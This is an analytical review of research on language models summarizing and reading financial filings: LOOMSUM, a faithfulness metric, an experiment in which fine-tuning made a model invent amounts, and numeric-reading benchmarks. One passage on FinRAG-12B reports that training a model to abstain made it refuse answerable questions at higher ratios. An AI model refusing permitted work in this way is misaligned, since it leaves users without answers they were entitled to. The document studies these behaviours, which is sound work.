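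Their clearest example is the 2015 annual report of Commerce Bancshares, a US bank. The report made three separate points:

- Total revenue rose by $25.7 million, of which $14.1 million was net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) and $11.6 million was other income.
- Interest income from loans rose by $10.2 million because average loans grew by $609.0 million, although lower rates offset part of the gain.
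- The bank's net yield, its margin on lending and investing, fell from 3.00% to 2.94% because interest rates remained low.

GPT-5-nano, given the whole document, wrote that revenue had risen by $25.7 million because low rates had reduced the yield to 2.94%. Both figures are right, and the bank did discuss the effect of low rates, but low rates hurt its revenue. A second method attributed the fall in yield to the growth in loans. A third attributed the $14.1 million rise in net interest income to trust fees, card fees and mortgage revenue, which are sources of noninterest income. An analyst who relied on the third summary would misunderstand how the bank makes its money, and checking the $14.1 million against the report would not reveal the mistake.

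Another example is a provision for credit losses, which is money a lender sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Setting this money aside reduces the lender's income, and releasing some of it when the outlook improves increases income. In one report in the dataset, the table showed that a $10.8 million provision was a benefit that had raised net interest income from $51.4 million to $62.2 million. The text mentioned only "credit loss provisions of $10.8 million", which sounds like a cost. A model therefore had to combine the text with the table to understand the figure.

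One method, which converted table cells into sentences before summarizing, repeated the $10.8 million as a provision. A reader who took it for a cost and subtracted it from $51.4 million would get $40.6 million, $21.6 million too low. Another method's summary omitted the figure and included only a statement that future losses were uncertain. The summary from LOOMSUM, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, had the correct benefit and both correct income figures.

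The paper also marks down the summary that GPT-5-nano wrote from the whole document, but that verdict is debatable. The summary correctly called the $10.8 million a net recovery and attributed it to better-than-expected loan performance. This explanation is missing from the short source extract in the paper, but it may well be right. Great Ajax (2020), which appears to be the company, gave the same reason for releasing part of its provision in the second quarter of that year. Its fourth-quarter results, published on Business Wire, use the same unusual wording as the reference summary and report further recoveries in the third and fourth quarters. The summary's clearest fault is that the published extract from it omits the effect on net interest income, which is more a dropped figure than a false connection.

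### How LOOMSUM works

LOOMSUM tries to prevent these errors by settling the connections before it writes anything. It needs no extra training. An ordinary language model carries out five steps:

1. **Splitting.** The model breaks the text and the tables into atomic claims, short statements with one checkable fact each. Every claim keeps its company, item, value, unit and period, along with its location in the report.
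2. **Linking.** The model looks for text claims that explain, compare or qualify a table claim, and records each pair with the relation between them. Its instructions allow it to link existing claims but not to add new facts.
3. **Merging.** The model combines claims that repeat the same point. It keeps claims apart if their values, periods or trends conflict.
4. **Planning.** The model chooses the claims for the summary, puts them in order and notes which links the summary must preserve.
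5. **Writing.** The model writes the summary from the plan, with a few examples from the training data as a guide. Each sentence carries the identifiers of the claims behind it, so a reader can trace it to the report.

With GPT-5-nano, the whole process cost about 1.5 cents and took two minutes per report on the results test. Its weakness is that the same model performs every step, and no separate program checks the links. If the model pairs a figure with the wrong explanation in the second step, the plan will keep the mistake and the identifiers will make it look well sourced.

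### A score for faithfulness

Liu and colleagues' number scores cannot detect a false connection, so Zhou and colleagues devised another one, Table-Grounded Faithfulness. It compares the summary with the source and ignores the managers' text. A model first splits the summary into claims and retrieves the relevant evidence for each from the report. A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then rates the claim from 1 to 5 on up to three questions:

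- **Numeric grounding (N):** is the figure right, including its item, unit and period?
- **Analysis support (A):** does the source support the trend or explanation?
- **Relation consistency (R):** does the source connect this figure with this explanation?

The judge rates each claim three times. The program subtracts 1 from each rating, divides by 4 and takes the average, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. The score of the whole claim depends on its type:

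| Type of claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Figure only | N |
| Explanation only | A |
| Figure joined to an explanation | min(N, A, R) |

The summary's score is the average of its claims' scores, but each claim's score is the lowest score among its parts. Using the lowest score matters for claims like the false one about Commerce Bancshares. Suppose the judge gave 1 to the $25.7 million, 1 to the low interest rates, and 0 to the link between them. An average would be 0.67, which makes the claim look mostly correct. The minimum is 0, which is better for a reader because the sentence was meant to explain the rise.

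Like the error rates in the first section, this score does not account for what a summary leaves out. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second measure, grounded claim coverage. For each claim in the managers' text, the judge finds the closest claim in the summary and rates the match. The program multiplies this rating by the faithfulness of the matching claim, then averages over all of the managers' claims. A claim that the summary omits or gets wrong adds little or nothing to the average.

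### Results with GPT-5-nano

The main comparison used GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting. These results cover three ways of using it, plus TextRank, an older program that summarizes by copying sentences from the source. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | Liquidity: faithfulness | Liquidity: coverage | Results: faithfulness | Results: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank, copied sentences | 65.9 | 12.1 | 63.2 | 12.3 |
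| Whole document | 69.3 | 17.8 | 68.2 | 14.7 |
| Retrieved passages and table rows | 76.3 | 14.8 | 69.5 | 13.1 |
| LOOMSUM | 79.4 | 18.0 | 71.4 | 17.8 |

LOOMSUM beat the whole-document approach in faithfulness by 10.1 points on liquidity and 3.2 points on results. Its lead was smaller over retrieval, in which the model sees only the passages and table rows that a search selects. LOOMSUM also had the highest coverage in both tests. But on results its summaries averaged 562 tokens, more than twice the length of the other two methods' summaries, which gave it more room to match the managers' claims. On liquidity, where the lengths were closer, it led the whole-document approach in coverage by only 0.2 points.

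Zhou and colleagues then tested what each step contributed, in an ablation, which is an experiment that compares versions of a system with parts missing. They started with separate claims and added one step at a time:

| Version of LOOMSUM | Liquidity: faithfulness | Results: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims only | 58.9 | 55.6 |
| With linking | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| With linking and planning | 74.5 | 67.3 |
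| With linking, planning and examples | 79.4 | 71.4 |

Splitting the report into separate claims produced summaries that scored more than 10 points below those from the whole document, probably because splitting separates figures from the words that explain them. Every later step helped, but much of the gain made up for this initial loss.

LOOMSUM also depends heavily on the examples. Without them, it scored lower than plain retrieval in both tests, and lower than the whole-document approach on results. The other methods had no examples in the main comparison, so Zhou and colleagues reran them with the same ones. LOOMSUM's lead over retrieval, the next-best method, shrank to 2.0 points on liquidity and 1.0 on results, which they describe as marginal. The methods were practically level on number selection.

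The study provides good evidence that linking helps a system that has already split the report up, but only weak evidence that the whole procedure beats retrieving the right passages and showing the model a few good summaries. It also covers only small models. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on 500 reports from each dataset with GPT-4.1-mini and two open models with 8 billion parameters, but not with any of the larger models an investment firm would probably use in late 2026. A model that reasons at length before answering might make many of these connections correctly without help.

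### How far to trust the score

To test the judge, three people rated claims from the summaries of 150 reports without knowing which method had produced them or how the judge had rated them. Zhou and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets rank the claims in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Claims | Correlation between judge and people | Claims with identical ratings from all three people |
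|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric grounding | 167 | 0.52 | 69.5% |
| Analysis support | 171 | 0.31 | 71.9% |
| Relation consistency | 139 | 0.63 | 74.8% |

The judge did best on the question the score was designed for, whether a figure goes with its explanation. AlignScore and SummaC, two general measures of whether a text is consistent with its source, agreed with people much less closely on that question. On the results test, AlignScore gave 95 out of 100 to the method that converts table cells into sentences, while Table-Grounded Faithfulness gave it 64.

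The correlation of 0.31 for explanations is low, however, and the numeric one is only moderate. This is partly because people also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the three questions, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. With a judge this imprecise, a lead of one or two points is hard to interpret. The large number of test reports reduces random error, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the judge toward one style of writing.

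TextRank copies sentences word for word from a report, so they should nearly always be faithful to it, yet they scored only 63 to 66 out of 100. Some of them may be unclear without their context, and the judge may not always have received the right evidence. A score of 70 therefore does not mean that 30% of a summary's claims are false. The scores can be used to rank methods, but they do not give an error rate per number or per summary.

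### Saying less to make fewer mistakes

Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,390 examples from USTT, a set of short Chinese financial texts with tables. Each text has a summary that people wrote for the dataset, which *Beyond Pure Text* (2023) introduced. Here the copying program came first on faithfulness:

| USTT | TextRank | LOOMSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Number selection | 21.4 | 27.4 |
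| Grounded claim coverage | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 112 | 137 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to caution, since TextRank selects a few well-supported sentences and leaves out other important content. In one of their examples, the reference summary gave the latest exchange rates between the dollar and the yuan, how far each had moved in a week, and the gaps between them. TextRank copied a sentence about interest rates on loans between banks, which was accurate but contained no information about the exchange rates.

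The totals only partly support this explanation. TextRank's summaries were somewhat shorter and contained fewer of the reference figures, but their coverage of claims was almost the same as LOOMSUM's. Copying itself probably also helped, by keeping figures with their explanations. TextRank did better on the figures themselves, but LOOMSUM still scored higher on analysis support and relation consistency.

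The liquidity test on FINDSum shows the trade-off more clearly. Retrieval scored 7 points higher than the whole-document approach on faithfulness but 3 points lower on coverage. A model that receives only a few relevant passages has less material to confuse, but it cannot report a figure that the search missed. The better choice for an investor depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An investor who will read the filing anyway may prefer broad coverage and check the figures later, but one who will copy the summary's figures into a valuation needs them to be right.

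## A training experiment on why models invent figures

General-purpose models rarely invent figures in their summaries. The hand check by Cao and colleagues found only eight in 621, too few to show what causes them. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, produced many more by training a small model on financial tasks until most of its summaries contained amounts with no basis in the source. They conclude that training on financial writing causes models to invent figures, and that arithmetic training makes the problem worse. The evidence about financial writing is strong, at least for this model, but the evidence about arithmetic is weak and some of it suggests the opposite.

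### The models and the inputs

Li and Liu started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialized set of examples. Their method, QLoRA, compresses the original model and trains a few extra weights on top of it, so they could finish the training in a few hours on a single graphics card.

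The writing examples asked for summaries, key points and risk factors. Li and Liu generated them from public financial texts. The questions covered accounting concepts and terms, and the arithmetic examples asked for results such as ratios and growth rates from made-up tables. Different mixtures gave four new versions of the model:

| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Original model | None |
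| Writing model | 1,000 writing |
| Combined model | 1,000 writing, 500 questions, 2,000 arithmetic |
| Volume-matched model | 3,500 writing |
| Arithmetic model | 2,000 arithmetic |

Every model except the arithmetic one then summarized 240 inputs, 160 of them synthetic and 80 excerpted from real 10-Ks. Half of each group contained no absolute amounts, although some had percentages. This is the best feature of the design, because any amount in a summary of those inputs is invented, and nobody has to judge whether it is a fair rounding or belongs to another year.

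The experiment tests summaries of short snippets. The synthetic inputs with amounts had a median length of 38 tokens, and the rest had a median of 87. A whole MD&A contains 488 numbers on average and would never lack amounts. But a product that shows the model only selected passages could easily give it one with a growth rate and no dollar figure.

### Three levels of detectability

Li and Liu sort inventions by how hard they are to detect:

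| Level | Example | How the detector looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Searches for a currency next to a number |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Extracts amounts without a currency and looks for them in the source |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | Searches for claims about trends, then for the same key word in the source |

An invented percentage belongs to the covert-implicit level. The results are error rates per summary, based on the detector's flags:

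| Version | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Writing model | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Volume-matched model | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Combined model | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives the combined model's overt rate as 98%. That number probably comes from an earlier version of the experiment, because the appendix compares several results with "original findings" from a smaller sample.

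Li and Liu warn that a search for overt inventions alone could miss most of the problem. In their own results it caught the most. The covert rates are also much less reliable, as a hand check of the detector showed. Two people independently labeled the summaries of 50 inputs, and Li and Liu compared the detector with the labels on which both agreed:

| Level | Clean summaries wrongly flagged | Inventions missed | Agreement between the two people (Cohen's kappa) |
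|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 13.0% | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| Covert-explicit | 3.8% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| Covert-implicit | 12.0% | 45.7% | 0.45 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The detector missed almost half of the covert inventions, even though this comparison left out the cases the two people disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest.

At the covert-implicit level, the detector ranked the original model as the worst of the four because the detector looks for the same key word in the source. It can therefore flag a faithful paraphrase, such as "sales increased" for "sales rose". Eight of its nine false alarms at this level involved the original model. Only the overt rates are reliable enough to base conclusions on.

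### Results by type of input

These are the numbers of summaries with at least one overt flag:

| Inputs | Original model | Writing model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10-K excerpts, no amounts (40) | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| 10-K excerpts, with amounts (40) | 14 | 36 | 34 |

(The original model's counts add up to 15, or 6.3% of 240, and the writing model's to 199, or 82.9%. The published totals are slightly lower, and the difference doesn't matter.)

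When the input contained no amounts, the original model invented one in 0.8% of its summaries, the writing model in 96.7%, and the combined model in 90.0%. This difference is the central result, and no plausible fault in the detector could explain it. Producing it took only about 60 weight updates, from one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 16.

The same rows contradict the claim that arithmetic training made invention worse. Where the source had no amounts, the combined model invented them less often than the writing model, and on the 10-K excerpts its rate was 70%, compared with 90%. With only 40 excerpts, some of that improvement may be chance. But the whole increase in the overall rate, from 82.5% to 90.8%, comes from the synthetic inputs with amounts. On every other type of input, the combined model did as well or better.

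Inputs with amounts are also where the overt detector is least reliable, because it can flag an amount that the model copied correctly. It flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries of 10-K excerpts with amounts, but Li and Liu inspected them and found that the amounts were in the source. In the hand check, six of the seven overt false alarms involved the original model. This is some evidence that the detector is more reliable for the fine-tuned models, which probably did invent amounts in many of these summaries. But the hand check covered only 28 inputs with amounts, so the exact rates are unreliable. Even if the jump from 47 to 76 is real, it occurred only on tiny made-up tables.

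### The run matched for training volume

Li and Liu had trained the combined model on 3,500 examples and the writing model on only 1,000, so the amount of training might have explained the difference between them. To test this, they trained the volume-matched model on 3,500 writing examples. Its overt rate was 64.6%, 17.9 points below the writing model's and 26.2 points below the combined model's. They conclude that the kind of training matters rather than the amount.

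In all 27 synthetic cases that Li and Liu inspected, however, the volume-matched model repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. Most of the repeated figures were correct, and the repetition left little room for anything else, including invented figures.

The repetition makes both the 17.9-point drop and the 26.2-point rise unreliable, because both are measured from the same 64.6%. Li and Liu accept this for the drop but not for the rise. If the model would have invented more without the repetition, the rise is too large by the same amount. They also give only an overall rate for this version, without the separate result for inputs that contain no amounts. The run shows that more financial writing did not fix the problem, but it cannot isolate the effect of the questions and arithmetic.

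### Stock phrases

Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. One test input was an excerpt, with no dollar amounts, in which Nvidia reported that data center revenue had grown by 142% in fiscal 2025. The original model paraphrased it and kept the 142%. The writing model gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a fall in operating income. The combined model also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. It put the rise in data center revenue at 14%, about a tenth of the true rate.

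Li and Liu call this template injection, the insertion of memorized stock phrases whatever the input. They counted how many summaries contained each phrase:

| Phrase | Writing model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "growth of 11%" | 9% | 20% |

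The original model used none of them. When half of a model's summaries of 240 different inputs contain "USD 1011 million", the number clearly does not come from the inputs.

Li and Liu also point out that the detector flagged 84% of the writing model's summaries that contained a stock phrase, and none of the four that did not. This adds little, because one of the phrases, "USD 3.3 billion", is itself an overt invention, so the two counts are bound to be correlated. The most common phrase, "operating cash flow of USD", can also introduce a correct figure. The detector found no invented amount in 37 of the writing model's summaries that contained a stock phrase.

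It is less clear whether the model memorized the amounts themselves. Li and Liu say they don't know where it learned them. They built the training data and could easily search it for "USD 1011 million", but they don't report doing so. The model may instead have learned only the sentence, with a gap for the number. The software always picked the most probable next token, so it would tend to fill that gap with the same digits each time. The stock amounts look like they were produced this way, since 1011, 1033, 1038 and 1111 use very few different digits. Either way, the amount comes from the training and has nothing to do with the company.

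The difference matters for one of Li and Liu's proposed safeguards, a filter for amounts that a model is known to repeat. The combined model had largely replaced the writing model's repeated amounts with its own, so a firm would need a new list after every round of training. The filter would also miss many cases, since the detector flagged 16 of the combined model's 33 summaries without a listed phrase. If the source contains no amounts, a program can flag any amount in the summary. Li and Liu also suggest sending such inputs to the original model, but they tested neither the filter nor the rerouting.

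### Skill with numbers and restraint in stating them

Li and Liu explain their results by separating two abilities. Numerical competence is the ability to calculate correctly when asked. Numerical discipline is the tendency not to state amounts when the source has none, and they measure it as

discipline = 100% − overt rate on inputs without amounts

Ordinary training examples show a model how to write a good figure, but not when to leave one out. If every financial summary in the training data includes revenue, growth and cash flow, the model may learn that a summary needs all three. A firm that tested the writing model only on other tasks might not notice the problem. On an automatic scale from 1 to 5, with ten examples per task, fine-tuning raised the model's scores from 3.8 to 4.9 for lists of key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for lists of risk factors, but lowered its score for summaries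 from 4.7 to 1.6.

By this measure, discipline is 99.2% for the original model, 3.3% for the writing model and 10.0% for the combined model. Training on the questions and arithmetic therefore improved discipline slightly, although Li and Liu say this training damaged it.

Li and Liu gave 50 financial calculations to the arithmetic model, which had been trained only on arithmetic. It got 6% exactly right and 32% within 1%, while the original model got none within 1%. They conclude that poor arithmetic was not the primary cause of the invented figures. The result is poor support for that conclusion, because the arithmetic model was still off by more than 1% on about two-thirds of the calculations. The arithmetic model also wrote none of the summaries, and Li and Liu report no calculation scores for the models that did.

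The conclusion is still probably right, for a reason the paper hardly uses. The original model failed all 50 calculations yet almost never invented an amount, so poor arithmetic was not enough to cause invention. A model also isn't calculating anything when it adds a cash flow figure to a passage with no amounts.

### Other evidence on finance-specific training

The experiment used one small model, which was three years old by late 2026, and a narrow set of synthetic examples. No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted invented figures in summaries before and after financial fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models answer questions about supplied documents, and these suggest that the effect is usually much milder.

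*Fin-RATE* gives Li and Liu some support. Four of the 17 models it tested were fine-tuned for finance. When a question spanned several companies or years, the finance models made fewer numerical errors than general open models but hallucinated more than any other group. The paper attributes this to "template-based guessing", in which a model fills in missing numbers from familiar financial patterns. Li and Liu describe something very similar. But the comparison is between different models, three of which have only 7 to 14 billion parameters according to their names, so size or age could account for some of the gap. A finance model, Fin-R1, also had the best score on questions about a single passage, with 57.5% compared with 43.0% for GPT-5 with web search.

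*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) compares general models before and after fine-tuning on about 2 million examples. Just over half of the examples concerned finance. The rest included translation, general knowledge and answers based on supplied documents (8%). A model judge then graded faithfulness (the share of claims that the supplied document supported) and the error rate (the share of claims that were wrong when compared with a reference answer).

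| Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Faithfulness fell by at most six points, and some of that drop may come from errors in the judge's scoring. In one case the document contained two cash flow figures, 5,641 and 9,108, without saying which year each belonged to. The fine-tuned Llama answered "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, and the judge gave it 0.20. The original Llama put 9,108 in a full sentence and got 1.00. Caillaut and colleagues think the judge penalized their models for short answers. They also distrust many of the reference answers, which makes the improvement in error rates uncertain too. Neither measure tests figures separately,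 but both would probably have revealed a collapse like the one in Li and Liu's experiment.

The difference may come from how far training moves a model from its earlier behavior. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on related facts it had already learned. After being trained that Bergadena, a fictional city, was in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own outputs to keep it close to its earlier behavior, reduced these errors, as did freezing some of its parameters.

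Results in finance fit this. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on financial material lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a finance test from 75.2 to 72.0, while a self-distilled version of the training raised it to 78.0. Both studies measured the accuracy of answers, so they don't show whether self-distillation would stop a model from adding amounts to a summary.

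Models also seem to hold back from answering more often when directly trained to do so. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to answer banking questions from supplied passages. Their training data included 17,795 examples in which the passages did not contain the answer and the correct response was "I don't know". On 258 test questions, the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 4.3% to 12.0%. This doesn't prove that the model invented less. The training also lowered its score for citing sources from 80.2 to 73.1, and a combined measure of correct and complete answering from 0.964 to 0.936.

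Katerenchuk and colleagues tried making 10% to 30% of the training examples unanswerable and settled on 22%. With too few, the model kept giving unsupported answers, and above 26% it refused too many questions that it could have answered. A summarizing model trained this way could similarly leave out figures that the filing contains.

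## Tests of reading and calculating single figures

Readers can rarely tell from a summary why a figure is wrong. Suppose a model writes that net income at Harrow Tools, the made-up company from the first section, fell by 45%, when it actually fell by 31%. The model may have divided the fall by the 2025 profit instead of the 2024 profit, which gives 45%, or it may have misread one of the two amounts. Researchers therefore also test reading and calculating separately from summarizing, using questions that have a single right answer. A program can grade thousands of these answers, whereas Cao and colleagues checked 60 summaries by hand.

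### FAITH: restoring a hidden number

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, took sentences from the MD&A of real 10-Ks, hid one number in each, and asked a model to restore it. The model saw the tables in the MD&A, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the one with the gap. The correct answer was the company's original number.

This only works if the hidden number has one right answer and the model is given the information needed to find it. "Revenue increased by ___" could take a dollar amount or a percentage, so the prompt included a hint about which to give. Many numbers in an MD&A also have no basis in its tables. In a pilot with nine companies, financial experts judged only 300 of 1,124 numbers answerable. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then labeled the same numbers. The experts agreed on 276 of the 287 numbers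 that all three models labeled answerable. Zhang and colleagues used such unanimous votes to build the main set, which has 2,406 numbers from the 2024 filings of 453 large US companies.

They sorted the numbers into four classes by the work needed to restore them. The examples here use Harrow's figures:

| Class | Example | Pilot set | Main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Net sales were $412.7 million | 212 | 1,606 |
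| Comparison of one item across periods or categories | Net sales grew by 10.0% | 58 | 635 |
| Calculation from two items | Gross profit was 36.0% of net sales | 22 | 135 |
| Calculation from three or more items, or in several steps | Net income before the impairment charge was 8.6% of net sales (ignoring tax) | 8 | 10 |

Experts assigned the classes in the pilot. In the main set, each model classified its own reasoning, and each number went into the class most common among the models that got it right. The four classes contain 2,386 numbers, leaving 20 unclassified, presumably because no model restored them.

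Sixteen models took the test, and each wrote out its reasoning before answering. The grading program treated "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as equal and allowed for rounding, but the unit also had to match. These are the percentages of correct answers in the main set for nine of the models:

| Model | All | Lookup | Comparison | Two items | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
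| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.9 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

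The other seven scored between 30.6% and 88.7% overall. At least one of Claude Sonnet 4's published figures must be wrong. Its 82.6% on comparisons, combined with its results in the other classes, gives an overall score of about 92%, not the published 95.6%, which would require about 96% on comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the reasoning gets more complex. The pilot supports this, since all 16 models did worse on comparisons and on two-item calculations than on lookups. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93.9% on lookups, 87.9% on comparisons and 72.7% on two-item calculations. But in the main set, half of the models did better on two-item calculations than on lookups.

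Scale errors may explain the reversal. A lookup usually asks for a dollar amount, so the model has to work out whether the table is in thousands or millions, while a ratio of two items is usually a percentage and has no such scale. Zhang and colleagues found that scale errors, such as "$150" for "$150 million", were among the most important errors. Correcting them alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. The hardest class has only ten numbers in the main set, so each changes the score by ten percentage points, and the class is too small to support a conclusion.

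The scores also partly reflect formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value for 97.8% of the numbers, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.8%, but lost almost six points because its units did not match. An answer that omits the dollar sign fails under the grading rule, although the omission would mislead few readers of a financial summary.

The main set includes only numbers that all three voting models labeled answerable, which makes the test somewhat easier. In the pilot, 24 of the 300 numbers that experts considered answerable did not get a unanimous vote, and these were probably among the harder ones. The three models also took the test, so none of them was tested on a number it had already labeled unanswerable.

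### One item from the test

One of the hidden numbers the model had to restore was the $20.2 million that a property company's Fund V paid for 90% of a venture. The company's 10-K also stated that the venture had bought a shopping center, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. That would be right if the venture had paid entirely in cash, but it had also borrowed. A table gave the company's own share of the center as 18.1% and its share of the debt as $7.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used them:

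1. The whole debt was 7.2 ÷ 0.181, or about $39.7 million.
2. The venture's owners had therefore put in 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million.
3. Fund V's 90% of that was $20.2 million.

Both models gave the wrong answer because they left out the mortgage. They multiplied correctly, and their result looks plausible next to a price of $62.1 million.

### Calculation without reading

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested only the models' arithmetic, not their reading. They wrote 100 problems of eight types, such as growth rates, profit margins and earnings per share, and told each model to reply with only the number. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.1 or within 1% of the exact result.

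| Model | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 29% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 100 | 72% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 50 | 98% |

Mistral-7B, from the same family as the model that Li and Liu fine-tuned, got none of the quarterly changes, yearly changes or gross margins right, but it was 75% accurate on earnings per share. Its mistakes looked plausible, such as reporting a 6.83% rise in revenue when revenue had fallen 9.44%, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion.

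Ministral 3 8B is a newer model of about the same size. It handled margins and earnings per share, but whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, giving 11.30 instead of −11.30, for example. A summary could still be correct without the sign if it said "fell by 11.3%", but "grew by 11.3%" would lead an investor to mistake a decline for growth.

GPT-5 missed one of the 50 problems, an average over three quarters that it gave as 24.71 instead of 24.05. With so few problems, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. The scoring tolerance was also generous for small numbers, and would accept earnings of $3.05 per share where the exact figure was $3.13, which an investor would call an error.

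The ban on written working probably made the test harder for all three models, since models tend to calculate better when they can write out the steps. In another test, *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which used spreadsheets about investment funds, GPT-5.2 answered 57.7% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 80.4% with it.

A score labeled "calculation errors" may also contain very little bad arithmetic. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined a contest in which systems had to give both the value reported in a filing and the correct value. If a system got the first right and the second wrong, the contest recorded a calculation error. But for one group of cases, the correct value was the reported value with its sign reversed, at least in all 110 published practice cases. At least 11 of the 12 calculation errors by one joint winner, and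 12 of the 13 by the other, were in that group. In those cases, the systems had apparently picked the wrong fact or method.

### Wrong unit, wrong column, wrong year

In a more direct test of how models misread filings, Nandula (2026, *Show Your Work*) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs, giving them three pages of the filing with each question. For 875 of the questions, the answer was on one of those pages. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of these correctly, and the worst 17.1%.

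The models also had to quote the line that they had used. In 944 cases across the ten models, the quotation was genuine and contained the number, but the answer was still wrong:

| Cause | Share of the 944 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column of the right line | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

One test question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. The line in the 10-Q reads "(1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", with losses in parentheses. Qwen3.5-9B answered −2,874, apparently the figure for the same months of 2026. The correct answer was a gain of 3,145.

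Accuracy also depended on where the number appeared. It averaged 79% for current-period figures in the main financial statements, about 67% for the previous period's figures in the same statements, and 46% for business segment figures. Accuracy was lowest for numbers in prose, at 41%, which is surprising because prose usually explains its numbers.

All five ranked models with a reasoning mode gave fewer wrong answers accompanied by genuine quotations when they used it. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 112 to 56. Answers were scored without regard to sign, so any missing minus signs were not counted as errors.

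### Questions that span several years

A summary usually compares this year with last year, and a model can find the right figures but assign them to the wrong years. In one example from *Fin-RATE*, a company got 70% of its revenue from one region in 2022 and 65% in 2023. The model swapped the two figures, so it reported an increase instead of a decrease. In another case, a model failed to take current assets and current liabilities from the balance sheet. It made up values for their ratio, a common measure of whether a company can pay its short-term bills, and reported the opposite trend.

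The test has 7,500 questions about the filings of 43 companies, split equally between single passages, comparisons of companies, and several years of one company. Its headline scores make models look worse than they are at numbers, because they treat an incomplete answer as a failure. The full results for GPT-5 with web search, given the right passages, separate the two:

| Questions (2,500 each) | Correct | Incomplete | Factually wrong | No real answer | Factually wrong, human experts |
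|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 1,074 | 1,036 | 384 | 6 | 18 |
| Several companies | 1,091 | 683 | 716 | 10 | 63 |
| Several years | 1,088 | 791 | 592 | 29 | 40 |

About 15% of GPT-5's answers about single passages contained a factual error, compared with under 1% of the experts' answers. For questions about several years, GPT-5's factual error rate rose to 24%. Fin-R1, the finance model with the best score on single passages, made 444 factual errors on them, more than GPT-5. It scored higher because fewer of its answers were incomplete.

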